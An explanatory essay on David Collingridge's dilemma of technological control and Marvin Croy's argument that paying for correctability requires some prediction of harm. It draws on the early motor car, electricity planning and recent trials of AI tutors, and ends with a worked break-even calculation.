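# Is it worth paying to keep a technology correctable when its harms cannot be reliably predicted?

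## What does it mean to keep a technology correctable?

A technology is correctable, or corrigible, when the people who live with it can find its mistakes quickly and cheaply, when those mistakes do little damage before they are fixed, and when fixing them takes little time or money. David Collingridge, who wrote on science and technology policy from the late 1970s to the early 1990s, based a theory of technological choice on this property in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that because nobody can foresee the harm a new technology will do, a society should prefer correctable ones. A correctable system may cost more to build than a rigid one, or do its job less well, and its buyers accept these drawbacks before they know whether anything will go wrong. In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Marvin Croy (1996) replied that nobody can tell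 whether correctability is worth these drawbacks without some ability to predict harm.

### The dilemma of control

According to Collingridge, people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know that it has, or will have, harmful effects and are able to change it. These conditions tend to hold at different times. While a technology is young, a government could still change it, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, control has become "costly and slow". Collingridge called this the dilemma of control, and many later writers call it the Collingridge dilemma. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (De Jong, 2025) describes it as a knowledge problem early on and a power problem later.

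Collingridge's example was the car. As Croy retells it, people in 1908 could easily have changed the car's design and use, but they could not have predicted air pollution, lead in petrol, the drain on non-renewable resources or the effects on social life. By Collingridge's time, those effects were well known, but the car's design and use had become very hard to change.

The record from 1908 supports his point about ignorance. On 29 July the House of Lords debated motor cars, of which Britain then had about 60,000. Hansard (1908), the official report of Parliament, shows that the peers worried mostly about dust. Lord Willoughby, who opened the debate, complained that motorists smothered roadside cottagers with it. He also cited 932 accidents and 215 deaths, compiled from the newspapers of 1907, and feared that the army would run short of horses. A Royal Commission had reported in 1906 that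 cars raised little dust below ten miles an hour and far more between twelve and twenty. In the trade press, Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* named dust as the chief cause of feeling against the car. The opening speeches in the Lords did not mention exhaust fumes or oil supplies.

The same debate fits less well with Collingridge's claim that a technology is easy to control early on, though cars were surely easier to control in 1908 than in 1980. Willoughby thought that motorists already had "every possible social and financial influence behind them", and he admitted that the police could not enforce the twenty-mile limit on the open road. Lord Montagu of Beaulieu, a keen motorist, warned that drastic legislation would hurt many workers and a large amount of capital. The government's spokesman preferred to wait for wider agreement, so that a new law would be permanent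 and "not have to be tinkered with continually", which is nearly the opposite of what Collingridge would have advised.

Lead is an awkward item on his list. Petrol did not yet contain it in 1908, so nobody could have been expected to object then. But at least one expert foresaw the harm before the technology was established. In the mid-1920s, when the United States was settling on leaded petrol, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson told a conference that lead was as serious a menace to public health as infectious disease, and that the poisoning would develop gradually and insidiously, according to the European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. The severity of the dilemma probably depends on the kind of harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds risks harder to manage when the causal mechanism is newly identified or when the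 harm depends on how people and institutions respond to the innovation. The car's effects on social life, unlike the toxicity of lead, are a good example of harm that depends on such responses.

### How technologies become entrenched

Collingridge attributed the rising cost of control to entrenchment. As a technology spreads, other technologies, investments and interests come to depend on it, until changing it means changing many other things too. *Locked into the car* (ACOLA, 2018), an Australian study, lists roads, car parks and repair facilities among the things that locked society into the car. In 1908 Montagu hoped that dustless paving, which Hampshire villages had already laid with good results, would do away with the dust cars raised. Paving roads to fix the car's best-known fault therefore also added to the network that later made the car so difficult to change.

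Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, compare an entrenched technology to a train on a track. They also object, fairly, that Collingridge is vague about when "early" ends and "late" begins. Without a date or at least a sign to look for, a regulator cannot tell which half of the dilemma applies.

Forecasts can also entrench a technology, as Collingridge's account of electricity planning shows. Planners who fear a shortage assume generous growth in demand and build large stations. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast appears to have been right. The planners count only one kind of error, the failure to supply what they had forecast, so another large station always seems safer than smaller plants or energy saving. Collingridge called this the hedging circle. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of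 control*, the fullest modern review of his work, discuss it alongside two other obstacles he identified. Competition narrows the range of options, because rival firms or states race to perfect the same design. Dogmatism protects favoured projects from criticism, particularly where the available experts work for the organisations promoting those projects.

### Why Collingridge gave up on better forecasts

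Collingridge thought it hopeless to try to escape the dilemma by predicting harm earlier and more accurately, for reasons he took largely from the philosopher of science Karl Popper. Popper held that scientists never prove their theories. They propose conjectures and try to refute them, and a theory gains standing by surviving these attempts. This is a form of fallibilism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism* defines as the thesis that no belief can ever have conclusive rational support.

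Collingridge extended Popper's philosophy from theories to decisions. In his doctoral thesis, *The fallibilist theory of value and its application to decision making* (1979), he rejected what he called justificationism, the view that a decision is rational only if the decision-maker can justify it. He argued instead that a decision is rational if people expose it to criticism and keep looking for evidence that it was wrong. A country cannot drop a mistaken power programme as easily as a scientist can drop a refuted theory, unless it prepared for that possibility when it chose the programme. Since any decision may prove mistaken, he concluded that people should favour decisions they can easily reverse.

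His main target was Bayesian decision theory, the standard account of rational choice. A decision-maker lists the possible states of the world $s$, gives each a probability $p(s)$, puts a value $v(a,s)$ on what each action $a$ would bring about in each state, and picks the action with the highest expected value:

$$EV(a)=\sum_s p(s)\,v(a,s)$$

An insurer with good mortality tables can maximise expected value because it is making a decision under risk, in which the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known. A legislator in 1908 had no such tables for the car's effect on city air, and might not have thought to consider it. The legislator faced a decision under ignorance, in which the probabilities are unknown and some of the outcomes may be too. Collingridge held that choices about new technologies are decisions under ignorance, so that maximising expected value would require information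 nobody has.

Many Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, so a person can always state one, however poor the evidence. This works for harms that somebody has thought of, but much less well for others. Feduzi and Runde, in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns*, argue that classical Bayesian methods are ill equipped for possibilities missing from the decision-maker's list, because the methods need that list first. The decision-maker can add an entry for "something else" and give it a probability of, say, ten per cent, but calculating expected value also requires a value for that entry, and it is hard to say how bad an unimagined outcome would be.

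Collingridge needed more than fallibilism to conclude that we should not rely on forecasts. Most epistemologists are fallibilists, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and they tend not to be sceptics. They think that people have plenty of knowledge, none of it beyond all doubt. A forecast can likewise be fallible and still be useful, as weather forecasts are. Collingridge also needed the claim that early forecasts about technology are too poor to act on. This is an empirical claim, and it may hold for some technologies and fail for others. Croy points out that Collingridge used "ignorance" both for the inability to list every future state of the world and for the inability to predict a technology's effects well enough to justify controlling it. Everyone is always ignorant in the first sense, but whether someone is ignorant in the second has to be checked case by case.

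Besides Popper, Collingridge drew on the American political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that governments do, and should, proceed by "muddling through". They make small changes to what already exists, and the groups affected keep adjusting to one another. Lindblom argued that this guards against the worst mistakes of central planning. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge drew a strong rule from this, which was to avoid decisions that cannot be taken incrementally. They think problems such as climate change pose a difficulty for the rule, because they seem to call for large and rapid transformations. They suggest that a series of small steps may add up to a large one, but concede that the tension remains.

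### The parts of corrigibility

Collingridge calls a decision corrigible if people can discover a mistake in it "quickly and cheaply", the mistake imposes only small costs, and people can eliminate those costs quickly and at little expense.

- Monitoring is the continuous scrutiny of a decision's real consequences in order to find mistakes.
- Response time runs from the moment the mistake begins to do harm until the correction takes effect.
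- Error cost is the damage done during that time.
- Remedy cost is the expense of applying the correction.

A rough sum shows how they fit together. Suppose that a mistake does damage at a steady rate $d$ per year, that finding and correcting it takes $T$ years, that the remedy costs $R$, and that monitoring costs $M$ over the whole period. Then the total bill is

$$C = M + dT + R$$

Real damage seldom accumulates so evenly, and some of it is permanent, but the sum makes explicit two things that the verbal definition only implies. $M$ must be paid whether or not a mistake ever turns up, and a cheap remedy does not make a technology correctable if $T$ is long. Everybody could see the dust from motor cars at once, so nearly all the delay came from resurfacing the roads. Slow lead poisoning was the opposite case, because much of the damage could build up before anyone was sure of it.

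Monitoring also needs people with an interest in finding mistakes. Collingridge worried about research fields dominated by a few experts. He called this the Kehoe problem, after the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings became the basis for an incorrect threshold for safe exposure. Collingridge therefore wanted monitoring to be a continuing public debate about both entrenched and new technologies. Genus and Stirling object that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected, or how weaker groups would be heard.

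Corrigibility is a wider concept than reversibility, which is the possibility of stopping a technology and undoing its effects. If a city could dismantle a motorway and restore the old streets, but only over twenty years and with a large part of its budget, the decision to build was reversible without being very corrigible. A decision with a permanent effect may still be easy to correct, provided the effect is small.

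Collingridge's approach to corrigibility lets a technology go ahead in a form that can be changed later. Banning it until somebody proves it safe would require the advance knowledge that he thought nobody could have. But corrigibility is not enough for some harms. De Jong gives the example of large quantum computers, whose core capability could undermine the security protocols now in use, and argues that adaptable design cannot fully remove such a risk. If the first serious mistake does most of the damage, even good monitoring will detect it too late to prevent most of the harm.

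AI researchers use "corrigibility" more narrowly, to mean that an AI system accepts correction by people. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) is a technical paper that uses the term this way.

### Steering, and keeping options open

Collingridge thought that his advice for deciding under ignorance could take any of three equivalent forms: make decisions that are easy to correct, choose systems that are easy to control, and keep future options open. All three can be understood by picturing a controller who guides a system through surroundings that bring various benefits and harms. The controller adjusts the system in response to signals about its behavior, and each adjustment takes time to work. Under ignorance, the controller cannot predict how much benefit or harm any system will bring, but can know beforehand how quickly a system responds and how much performance it loses while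 an error lasts. Collingridge concluded that people can judge flexibility by examining the system itself, without information about how it will interact with its environment.

The three overlap heavily. Errors are easy to correct in a system that responds quickly, and correcting an error requires another course of action to switch to. Calling them "equivalent" still seems too strong. A country that kept five energy technologies in reserve and monitored none of them would have options but no way of knowing when to use one. Genus and Stirling find that Collingridge himself in places distinguishes controllability, which is how well society can redirect a technology's whole course, from corrigibility, which is how easily particular errors can be fixed. His list of equivalents also includes managing entrenchment, reducing the dogmatism of experts and making performance insensitive to error. The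 list is better read as a set of related measures than as one property with several names.

In electricity supply, for example, many small generating units leave more options open than a few very large ones, which need specialised and capital-intensive infrastructure. In a hypothetical case, a utility expects to need 1,000 megawatts of new capacity over ten years. It can order a single large station for $1,000 million, or ten 100-megawatt stations for $120 million each, one at a time as demand grows. If demand grows as expected, the small stations cost $1,200 million in all, and the utility has paid $200 million for flexibility it did not need. If growth stops at 600 megawatts, the utility has bought six small stations for $720 million, which is $280 million less than the large one would have cost.

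The utility in the example does not need to know why growth might stop, which attracted Collingridge to such choices. He gave four signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, high capital intensity and dependence on specialised infrastructure. An engineer can check all four before construction begins. Collingridge later applied them to projects that included nuclear power and the US space shuttle. He advised favouring options with low fixed costs when the cost of a future remedy is unknown, because less money is lost if the choice proves wrong.

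### What correctability costs

The extra $20 million for each small station represents lost economies of scale. Collingridge acknowledged this kind of expense, writing that high flexibility is "generally similarly expensive" to high controllability and corrigibility, which "usually have to be paid for". But there are exceptions. *Small is Profitable*, a book on small-scale electricity generation, argues that small units follow demand more closely, tie up less idle capital and leave it idle for a shorter time. Their short lead times also let a buyer benefit when equipment gets cheaper. Where those savings outweigh the lost economies of scale, flexibility costs nothing extra, so the question of whether it is worth paying for arises only in the other cases.

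Collingridge's book uses the phrase "control cost" in two ways. On page 33, as Genus and Stirling report, it means the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision, so an easily controlled technology has a low control cost. In the passage from page 38 that Croy quotes, high control costs are what people have to pay to get high controllability. The same technology can therefore have a low control cost in the first sense and a high one in the second. To avoid confusion, this report calls the first the remedy cost, meaning the expense of a correction once somebody has found a mistake. It calls the second the price of correctability, meaning the extra expense, or the benefit forgone, that people accept in advance so that a correction will be possible. In the electricity example, the price of correctability is $200 million, which the utility pays in the hope that any later remedy will be cheap.

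Insisting on corrigibility can also mean losing technologies that would otherwise have been developed. Liebert and Schmidt fear that societies might stop developing new technologies altogether if they took Collingridge's criteria seriously. That would follow only if every technology had to be fully corrigible, whereas Collingridge mostly writes in comparative terms, favouring the more corrigible of the available paths. Applying a comparative rule still requires deciding how much extra a developer should pay for a little more corrigibility, and Croy thinks that decision unavoidably involves some prediction of harm.

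## Why might paying for correctability require predictions of harm?

Collingridge conceded that people usually have to pay for correctability, and Croy built his 1996 reply on that concession. He never numbered the steps, but his argument amounts to this:

1. Correctability has a price, in money, performance or time.
2. Early in a technology's life, nobody can estimate that price, or the error cost that correctability is meant to reduce.
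3. Developers must still decide how much correctability to buy, because they cannot spend everything they have on finding and fixing errors.
4. The certainty that some mistakes will happen does not show that they will be frequent or severe enough to repay the price.
5. So anyone who recommends paying for correctability needs some ability to predict harm, and Collingridge had denied that people have this ability when a technology is new.

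Croy illustrated the second step with Collingridge's own example. If nobody in 1908 could foresee that cars would pollute the air, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring their fumes or the damage the fumes would do. An engineer advised at the time to follow the most corrigible path would not have known which path that was. Croy thought it ironic that Collingridge put so much emphasis on a technology's early years, when change is still cheap, because that is when the cost of correctability is hardest to estimate.

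Croy accepted Collingridge's second premise in full only for the sake of argument. He thought people can make reliable predictions about most technologies "by degrees". The consequences of the electric car in 1990, for example, were much easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908. Collingridge cannot say how much correctability is worth buying if he insists that early prediction is impossible, but if he relaxes that claim, he has to allow forecasting again.

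### How much can anyone estimate early on?

Keeping a technology correctable usually costs money, though some technologies, such as small power stations, recover the cost of their flexibility. Croy adds that a developer who insists on being able to change course may also reach the goal late or lose it to somebody else. He gives the examples of the race to the moon, the search for a cure for AIDS and the rush to be first in a market. When a problem is that pressing, he thinks proceeding less flexibly can be at least as reasonable.

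The second premise groups together costs that differ in how easily they can be estimated. Engineers can often estimate the extra expense of a flexible design by ordinary methods. The utility choosing between one large power station and ten small ones could work out its $200 million from two price lists, without knowing what might go wrong. Even the cost of monitoring could have been estimated in 1908, provided somebody had thought of the harm. The accident figures that Lord Willoughby gave the House of Lords came from newspapers, and a government department could surely have estimated the cost of a better count. But nobody could have estimated the cost of searching for a harm that nobody had imagined, or the cost of the damage from it. Croy is therefore right about the error cost but overstates the difficulty of estimating the price.

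This helps Collingridge's case less than one might expect. Someone who knows the premium on an insurance policy, but not what it covers or how often such losses happen, still can't tell whether to buy it.

Unless correctability is free, someone has to decide how much of it to buy. If two designs cost the same and work equally well, a buyer can choose the one that is easier to correct knowing only that mistakes are possible. If that design costs more, the buyer needs some idea of how much more is too much.

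Croy applies this demand to only one side, though. A developer who saves money by building the rigid version is betting that the mistakes will be few or mild, and has no better evidence than anybody else. Croy wrote that only a reliable prediction of severe mistakes could justify the cost of controllability. By the same standard, a developer would need a reliable prediction of mild mistakes to justify refusing to pay it. Still, the cost is certain and the harm is not, which is some reason to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to spend the money. A year later, in *An Incrementalist View of Proposed Uses of Information Technology in Higher Education*, Croy (1997) leaned the other way, remarking that the people who start a technological change should arguably bear the burden of proof for their predictions about its effects.

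The fourth premise seems right, and Popper's fallibilism does not rebut it, because someone who knows only that every decision contains some mistake does not know how large the mistake is. Newton's mechanics, for example, turned out to be mistaken, but engineers still use it to design bridges because the error is negligible at the speeds and masses of road traffic. Croy made a similar point in 1997 about critics who worry that computers will damage education. He observed that the mere possibility of harm carries little weight with people who have to choose a system, because the critics specify neither how likely the harm is nor how large it would be.

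### Judging flexibility from the system alone

In *Critical Decision Making* (1982), Collingridge had argued that people can make decisions without such predictions. The controller he describes cannot know what either of two systems will yield in unpredictable surroundings, but can still choose between them because flexibility is to be "judged from the system itself".

Croy answered that people develop technologies to reach goals, not for the sake of flexibility, and they want the payoffs to exceed the costs. Collingridge never showed how flexibility leads to such payoffs, and he would have had to bring the environment back into his analysis to do so.

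The earlier sum for the total bill of a mistake, $C = M + dT + R$, makes it easier to see who is right about what. The part that matters here is $dT$, the yearly damage multiplied by the years until the correction takes effect. Suppose that a flexible machine costs $10 million more than a rigid one, and that its owners can put a mistake right in one year instead of six. If monitoring and remedy cost the same for both machines, flexibility saves

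$$d\,(T_{\text{rigid}}-T_{\text{flexible}}) = 5d$$

If the damage is $500,000 a year, the owners save $2.5 million and lose $7.5 million of the $10 million they spent. If it is $8 million a year, they save $40 million. Engineers could have found the five-year figure by examining the machines, which are identical in both cases, but the annual damage $d$ depends on who lives nearby, what they breathe, and how many machines are running.

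Even the five years depend on the kind of harm as well as the machine, because people notice some harms, such as dust, much sooner than others, such as lead poisoning.

Collingridge's inference is odd in any case. He accepts that the payoff depends on the environment, yet he infers that, because the controller cannot know the payoff, the choice must rest on whatever the controller can know. Someone buying a used car may be unable to find out whether the engine is sound but able to see the car's colour, and that doesn't make colour a good basis for choosing. Flexibility obviously has more to do with payoffs than colour has to do with an engine's soundness. But someone still has to show how much more, which requires knowing what sort of trouble technologies run into.

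De Jong raises a related objection about the design stage. To make a technology adaptable, designers need some foresight about which ethical problems may arise, so they still face the early lack of knowledge. In the power station example, ten small stations are easy to correct if the utility has overestimated demand, since it can stop at six. But if the problem is pollution from the chimneys, the utility has to fit filters at ten sites instead of one, which probably costs more. So an engineer can't say how flexible the system is without asking which mistakes it might have to recover from. This is a stronger point against Collingridge than Croy's, since Croy questioned only whether flexibility would be worth the cost.

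Collingridge could reply that some provisions help with many different mistakes. If a plant cost little to build, its owners lose little by scrapping it, whatever the reason. If they can switch it off, they can end any harm that occurs only while it is running. De Jong's objection therefore counts more against methods of modifying a technology than against plans for abandoning it.

 

Unlike someone who plans to abandon a technology, someone who plans to modify it has to guess which part will need modifying. But abandoning a technology does not remedy effects that persist, and some harms come with its intended function, as in de Jong's example of quantum computers. De Jong also observes that in practice flexibility is often reduced to periodic evaluation. A regulator who reviews a technology every five years but has no means of changing it pays for monitoring without being able to correct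 the problems it finds.

### What sort of prediction does the argument need?

Croy asks for "usefully accurate prediction" without saying exactly what people must be able to predict. At least three kinds of knowledge could qualify:

- A specific forecast tells people which harm a technology will do, for instance that exhaust fumes will foul city air.
- A track record tells them how often, and how badly, similar technologies have gone wrong.
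- Detectability is whether people can expect to notice a harm soon after it begins, even if they cannot say beforehand what it will be.

Collingridge's case against forecasting is mainly against specific forecasts, which Croy's argument does not need. A fire insurer does not need to know which house will burn. Similarly, a developer deciding how much correctability to buy needs a rough frequency and severity of harm, and a track record can supply both. The frequency needed to justify the purchase depends on its price. Croy described this kind of knowledge in 1997, noting that analysts recognise dangerous technologies either from records of their accidents and costs or by estimating these from the technologies' similarities and connections to others.

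The developer also needs to estimate how detectable a mistake would be, because correction cannot begin until somebody notices it. A track record is a poor guide to this because it omits harms that nobody noticed, so technologies whose damage is slow and hidden will look safer than they are.

On this reading Collingridge and Croy can both be right. Nobody in 1908 could have forecast the car's whole effect on cities, but somebody who knew what railways and factories had done might reasonably have expected serious trouble of some kind. The weak point is the choice of comparison, because anyone who compared the car to the bicycle, which was also a new road vehicle, would have expected much less harm.

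Croy had the same difficulty with educational computing. In 1996 he argued that correctability mattered there because people knew something of the risks. Television, radio, programmed texts and earlier computer courses had often disappointed their promoters, and had threatened certain educational values. In 1997 he wrote that there was no clear evidence that radio or television had worked against those values, and no established record of educational technology doing so either. He nevertheless recommended Collingridge's incrementalism, a policy of making small, slow and easily modified changes, "until the particular risks are empirically documented".

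That recommendation is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument. If the certainty of error cannot justify paying for correctability, it is difficult to see how a lack of documented risks could. Croy did not discuss the discrepancy, though a note in the 1997 article refers readers to the earlier one for a more critical treatment. He had written in 1996 that the strengths of American higher education far outweighed its weaknesses, so perhaps he thought that universities could go slowly without much harm. But that is also a prediction, and the enthusiasts disputed it. A paper for EDUCOM, an American organisation concerned with computing in universities, forecast that universities which adopted the technology piecemeal would lose public funding, and eventually their undergraduates, to other providers. The paper presented its starting assumptions about growing demand as observations, and Croy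 rightly objected that they were predictions with little evidence behind them.

Collingridge's later work offers another response to Croy's argument. According to Croy, Collingridge came to base his views on empirical studies of how organisations behave, and incrementalists claim that technologies which bring swift, radical change have a history of costly failures. If that claim is correct, this track record would give Collingridge the modest kind of prediction that Croy's argument requires, without a specific forecast.

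### Does complete ignorance support only a random choice?

Croy asked for predictions, and he also wrote that people in a state of "gross ignorance" have no reason to prefer one path of development over another. They may as well, he wrote, list the known alternatives and choose one at random, or divide their resources among those alternatives equally or randomly.

Croy's claim is too strong. Suppose that two designs cost the same and deliver the same benefits, but owners can stop only one of them. The owners of the stoppable design do at least as well whatever happens, and better if the design turns out to be harmful. They can see this without knowing any probabilities. Croy's claim is more plausible when the stoppable design costs extra, because then its owners do worse if no harm appears. Even then, some decision rules for ignorance give a definite answer, such as choosing the option whose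 worst outcome is least bad.

The two procedures Croy recommends, picking one path at random and dividing the money among several, are also not interchangeable. Someone who funds ten paths can watch how they turn out and move funds away from the failures, while a random pick commits all the money to one path. Croy gives no reason for treating the more flexible policy as merely equal to a random pick. Its drawback is that ten projects with a tenth of the budget each may all be too small to succeed.

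Croy's claim may also not apply often, because a planner who knows a project's lead time, unit size and capital cost already knows something about how much money a failure would lose. Croy thought the most interesting cases lie between complete ignorance and confident prediction.

### A varied set of paths

In those cases, when people know very little, he recommended pursuing a diverse set of alternatives and making sure that some of them are correctable. As their knowledge grows and more of their predictions succeed, the arguments for particular paths get better and variety matters less. Croy presented this as a more moderate version of Collingridge's advice, which he read as requiring every technology to be correctable. He held that his weaker claim, that only some of the alternatives should be correctable, takes less predictive accuracy to support.

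Paying for correctability does not obviously require predictions of harm. Suppose a ministry funds five designs for a new technology, and making each one easily correctable adds $10 million. Protecting one design instead of all five would cut the cost from $50 million to $10 million, but it would also cut the protection to a fifth, so each dollar would buy the same amount of protection.

The calculation changes if people can switch between designs. Users of all five can then move to a single correctable design if their own proves harmful, so making a second design correctable adds less protection than the first did. The first $10 million buys more protection than the last, so weaker evidence of harm is enough to justify it. Croy doesn't say this explicitly, but his claim appears to depend on something like it.

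The alternative also has to survive. Electric and steam cars were on sale alongside petrol cars in 1908, but the petrol car still became entrenched. A ministry that wants to keep an alternative available may have to go on paying for it long after buyers have chosen something else, and it will again need some idea of the harm it is guarding against to decide how long to pay. Universities may be better placed than carmakers to keep alternatives available. Croy suggested that if only a few universities adopted the most radical plans for computerised teaching, the differences among institutions would themselves provide a form of flexibility.

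He also favoured slow development. He argued that small steps produce fewer mistakes in a given period, leave more time to react to each one, and teach people about the risks before they depend on particular equipment. This is plausible for mistakes that show up on a small scale, but some problems, such as congestion, do not. A town with fifty cars could have studied their use for a decade and learned little about traffic jams.

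### Automated tutors and tools for teachers

Croy tested his proposal on educational computing, which aimed to give every student a private tutor. He quoted Patrick Suppes, a pioneer of computer-assisted instruction, who predicted in 1979 that by 2020 or shortly afterwards computer courses should offer the kind of dialogue Socrates had thought desirable. The date was about right, since Khan Academy, an American provider of online lessons, launched an AI tutor in 2023 that withholds answers and asks guiding questions. But Suppes was forecasting what the machines would be able to do, and predicting their effects on students is a separate problem.

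Developers in the 1990s could choose between two approaches. In Croy's usage, an expert system makes a teaching decision on its own, while a decision support system gives a teacher information and analysis for making it. He cited a 1989 expert system that eventually took over evaluating student work from graduate teaching assistants. He acknowledged that one system could do both.

Croy judged decision support more correctable than automated tutoring. It leaves most of the control with teachers, who can adapt to unfamiliar students and sometimes learn from a single case. Automated systems are better at repetition and can reach almost unlimited numbers of students. His judgement applied only if computers do not match people's capacity for judgement and learning. He wanted developers to pursue decision support "with as much vigor" as automated tutors, and did not propose abandoning the tutors.

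A recent experiment gives some reason to doubt that teachers' control is enough. Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, in *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, randomly gave teachers in a chain of Turkish schools an AI assistant, which most used to prepare lectures, syllabuses and exercises. Their students' intrinsic motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reports that average achievement did not change among the more than 2,800 students, but that it fell under teachers whose students had lower marks beforehand. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers revise what the assistant produces while weaker ones use it unchanged. Teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools, so the experiment did not compare AI with no AI. It also measured harm, while Croy's claim was about how easily people could correct it. But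 Croy expected correction to be easy because teachers would exercise judgement, and some of these teachers may not have done so.

Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging finding in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. They helped instructors design AI tools for their own classes, and exam results rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations. The instructors devised 33 types of use, from role-play to exam practice, which is close to the variety that Croy wanted. Many of the tools were tutors, so his two categories had largely merged. The trial did not randomly compare these tools with centrally designed ones, so it cannot show that the instructors' control caused the gains. The interviews with instructors are more direct evidence about correctability. About a third described technical friction and continual refinement, and one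 had rewritten a chatbot's instructions several times, but it still gave answers away.

Croy also claimed that nobody could predict the wider effects of such systems and that people would have to discover them through monitored use. Trials of AI tutors published in 2026 largely support him. In Sierra Leone, teachers built about half of their mathematics lessons around Google's Gemini for eight weeks, and Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a gain of 0.26 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied Khan Academy's tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years and found gains of 0.06 to 0.08 a year, about what students get from the same practice software without the tutor. At an American university, Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*,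 found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 among sections of the same course. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, doubts that the loss was so large, since only about 15 per cent of the students with access ever used the tutor. Even without that result, the amount of use would have been hard to predict from the software. In Sierra Leone, 69 per cent of students reached the requested twelve hours, far more than Google's researchers had expected, while the median student in Tennessee sent the tutor no messages on two-thirds of practice days. The trials differ in age group, subject and country as well as in the tutor, so nobody can say which difference explains the results.

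Croy wanted people to keep monitoring real uses in many local settings after release, which differs somewhat from running a trial. Educational researchers usually evaluate a program with a small group while they are improving it, and again with a larger group before releasing it widely. The University of Maryland did something in between. Its provost asked Liu to study the assistant before the university offered it to all 40,000 students, according to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026). Khan Academy corrected a tutor already in use. It saw that students were not seeking the tutor's help and redesigned it in 2026 to start automatically during practice. The redesign came about three years after launch, which is a long response time for software, since software is supposed to be easy to change.

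People who monitor a technology must also decide what to look for, and Croy said that educational values should guide them. In 1997 he singled out informal contact between students and teachers, because a review of more than thirty studies had linked it with achievement and with staying in college. Liu and colleagues later found that students who used the tutor were more likely than non-users in the same classes to report asking their instructors fewer questions. About a quarter of the instructors whom Li and colleagues interviewed also noticed changes in how students used human support, and one of them had fewer emails and office-hour visitors. Yet exam results in that trial went up. Croy had identified something the technology was likely to change nearly thirty years in advance, but he could not say whether students would be worse off for it.

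## How probable and how detectable must harm be before correctability pays?

Croy wrote that arguments for correctability need "some degree of predictive accuracy", but he gave no figure. The accuracy needed depends on how much correctability costs, how much a correction saves, and whether anyone would notice the harm in time to correct it. An example with invented numbers shows how these factors combine.

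A company can develop either of two versions of a technology. The rigid version earns 100 (in millions of dollars, say) if the technology proves harmless and loses 200 if it proves harmful, and nobody can stop it once it is running. The correctable version has the same payoffs if left running but costs $c$ more, and the company can shut it down after a few years for a loss of 20, whether or not the technology is harmful. Just before the company decides whether to shut it down, a monitoring programme gives a warning for 80 per cent of harmful technologies and 5 per cent of harmless ones.

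In this example, $c$ is the price of correctability, including monitoring. The loss of 20 covers the investment that the company cannot recover, the remedy cost, and any error cost up to the shutdown.

Suppose that the probability of harm, $p$, is 10 per cent, and that a thousand companies shut down whenever they receive a warning. The technology is harmful in 100 cases, and 80 of those companies receive a warning. Each of their shutdowns turns a loss of 200 into a loss of 20, which saves 80 × 180 = 14,400 in total. Among the 900 harmless cases there are 45 false alarms, each of which turns a profit of 100 into a loss of 20. These cost 45 × 120 = 5,400. The net saving is 9,000, or 9 per company, so a company should pay up to 9 for the correctable version.

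For any other probability of harm, the net gain from buying the correctable version and heeding the warning is

$$0.8 \times 180\,p \;-\; 0.05 \times 120\,(1-p) \;-\; c \;=\; 150p - 6 - c$$

Setting this to zero gives the break-even probability, above which correctability is worth its price:

$$p^{*}=\frac{c+6}{150}$$

Correctability that costs 3 is worth paying for only if harm is at least 6 per cent likely, and this threshold rises to 20 per cent if correctability costs 24.

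### When a company should ignore the warning

At a 4 per cent probability of harm, the thousand companies get 32 true alarms and 48 false ones. Heeding the true alarms saves 32 × 180 = 5,760 and heeding the false ones costs 48 × 120 = 5,760, so the companies gain nothing overall. Below 4 per cent, a company does better to carry on when the alarm sounds. It would then never use its ability to stop, so anything it paid for that ability would be wasted.

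This casts doubt on Collingridge's claim that people can judge flexibility from the system alone, because the technology is equally easy to stop at every value of $p$.

Real companies would probably investigate an alarm before closing a plant. That would rule out some false alarms and give the option some value even below 4 per cent, but an investigation takes time, and any real harm continues in the meantime.

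The calculation also includes everyone's losses, whereas a company might count only its own. Suppose that people living near the plant would bear most of the 200 in losses, and the company only 50. A true alarm then saves the company 30 instead of 180, and the company does better to ignore alarms unless harm is more than 20 per cent likely. A regulator who included the neighbours' losses would want the company to act on alarms when harm is only 5 per cent likely.

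### When harm is likely

Correctability becomes more valuable as harm becomes more likely, as the formula suggests, but only until $p$ reaches one third. Above that, the rigid version's expected value of $100-300p$ is negative and a sensible company would not build it, so the correctable version should be compared with developing nothing, which has a value of zero. Before subtracting its price, the correctable version has an expected value of $94-150p$ if the company heeds the warning.

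| Probability of harm | Rigid version | Correctable version, warning heeded, before its price | Most that correctability is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94 | 91 | 0 |
| 4% | 88 | 88 | 0 |
| 10% | 70 | 79 | 9 |
| 20% | 40 | 64 | 24 |
| 33⅓% | 0 | 44 | 44 |
| 50% | −50 | 19 | 19 |
| 65% | −95 | −3.5 | 0 |

The value of correctability is highest, at 44, when the probability of harm makes the company indifferent between building the rigid version and not building it. Correctability is worth nothing if the technology is almost certainly safe, or if the probability of harm is above about 63 per cent, in which case the company should not build the technology at all.

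In the 50 per cent row, correctability is worth at most 19. An advocate could easily exaggerate its value by citing the 69 by which the correctable version beats the rigid one, but nobody should pay that much, because the company can avoid the rigid version's losses by not building that version.

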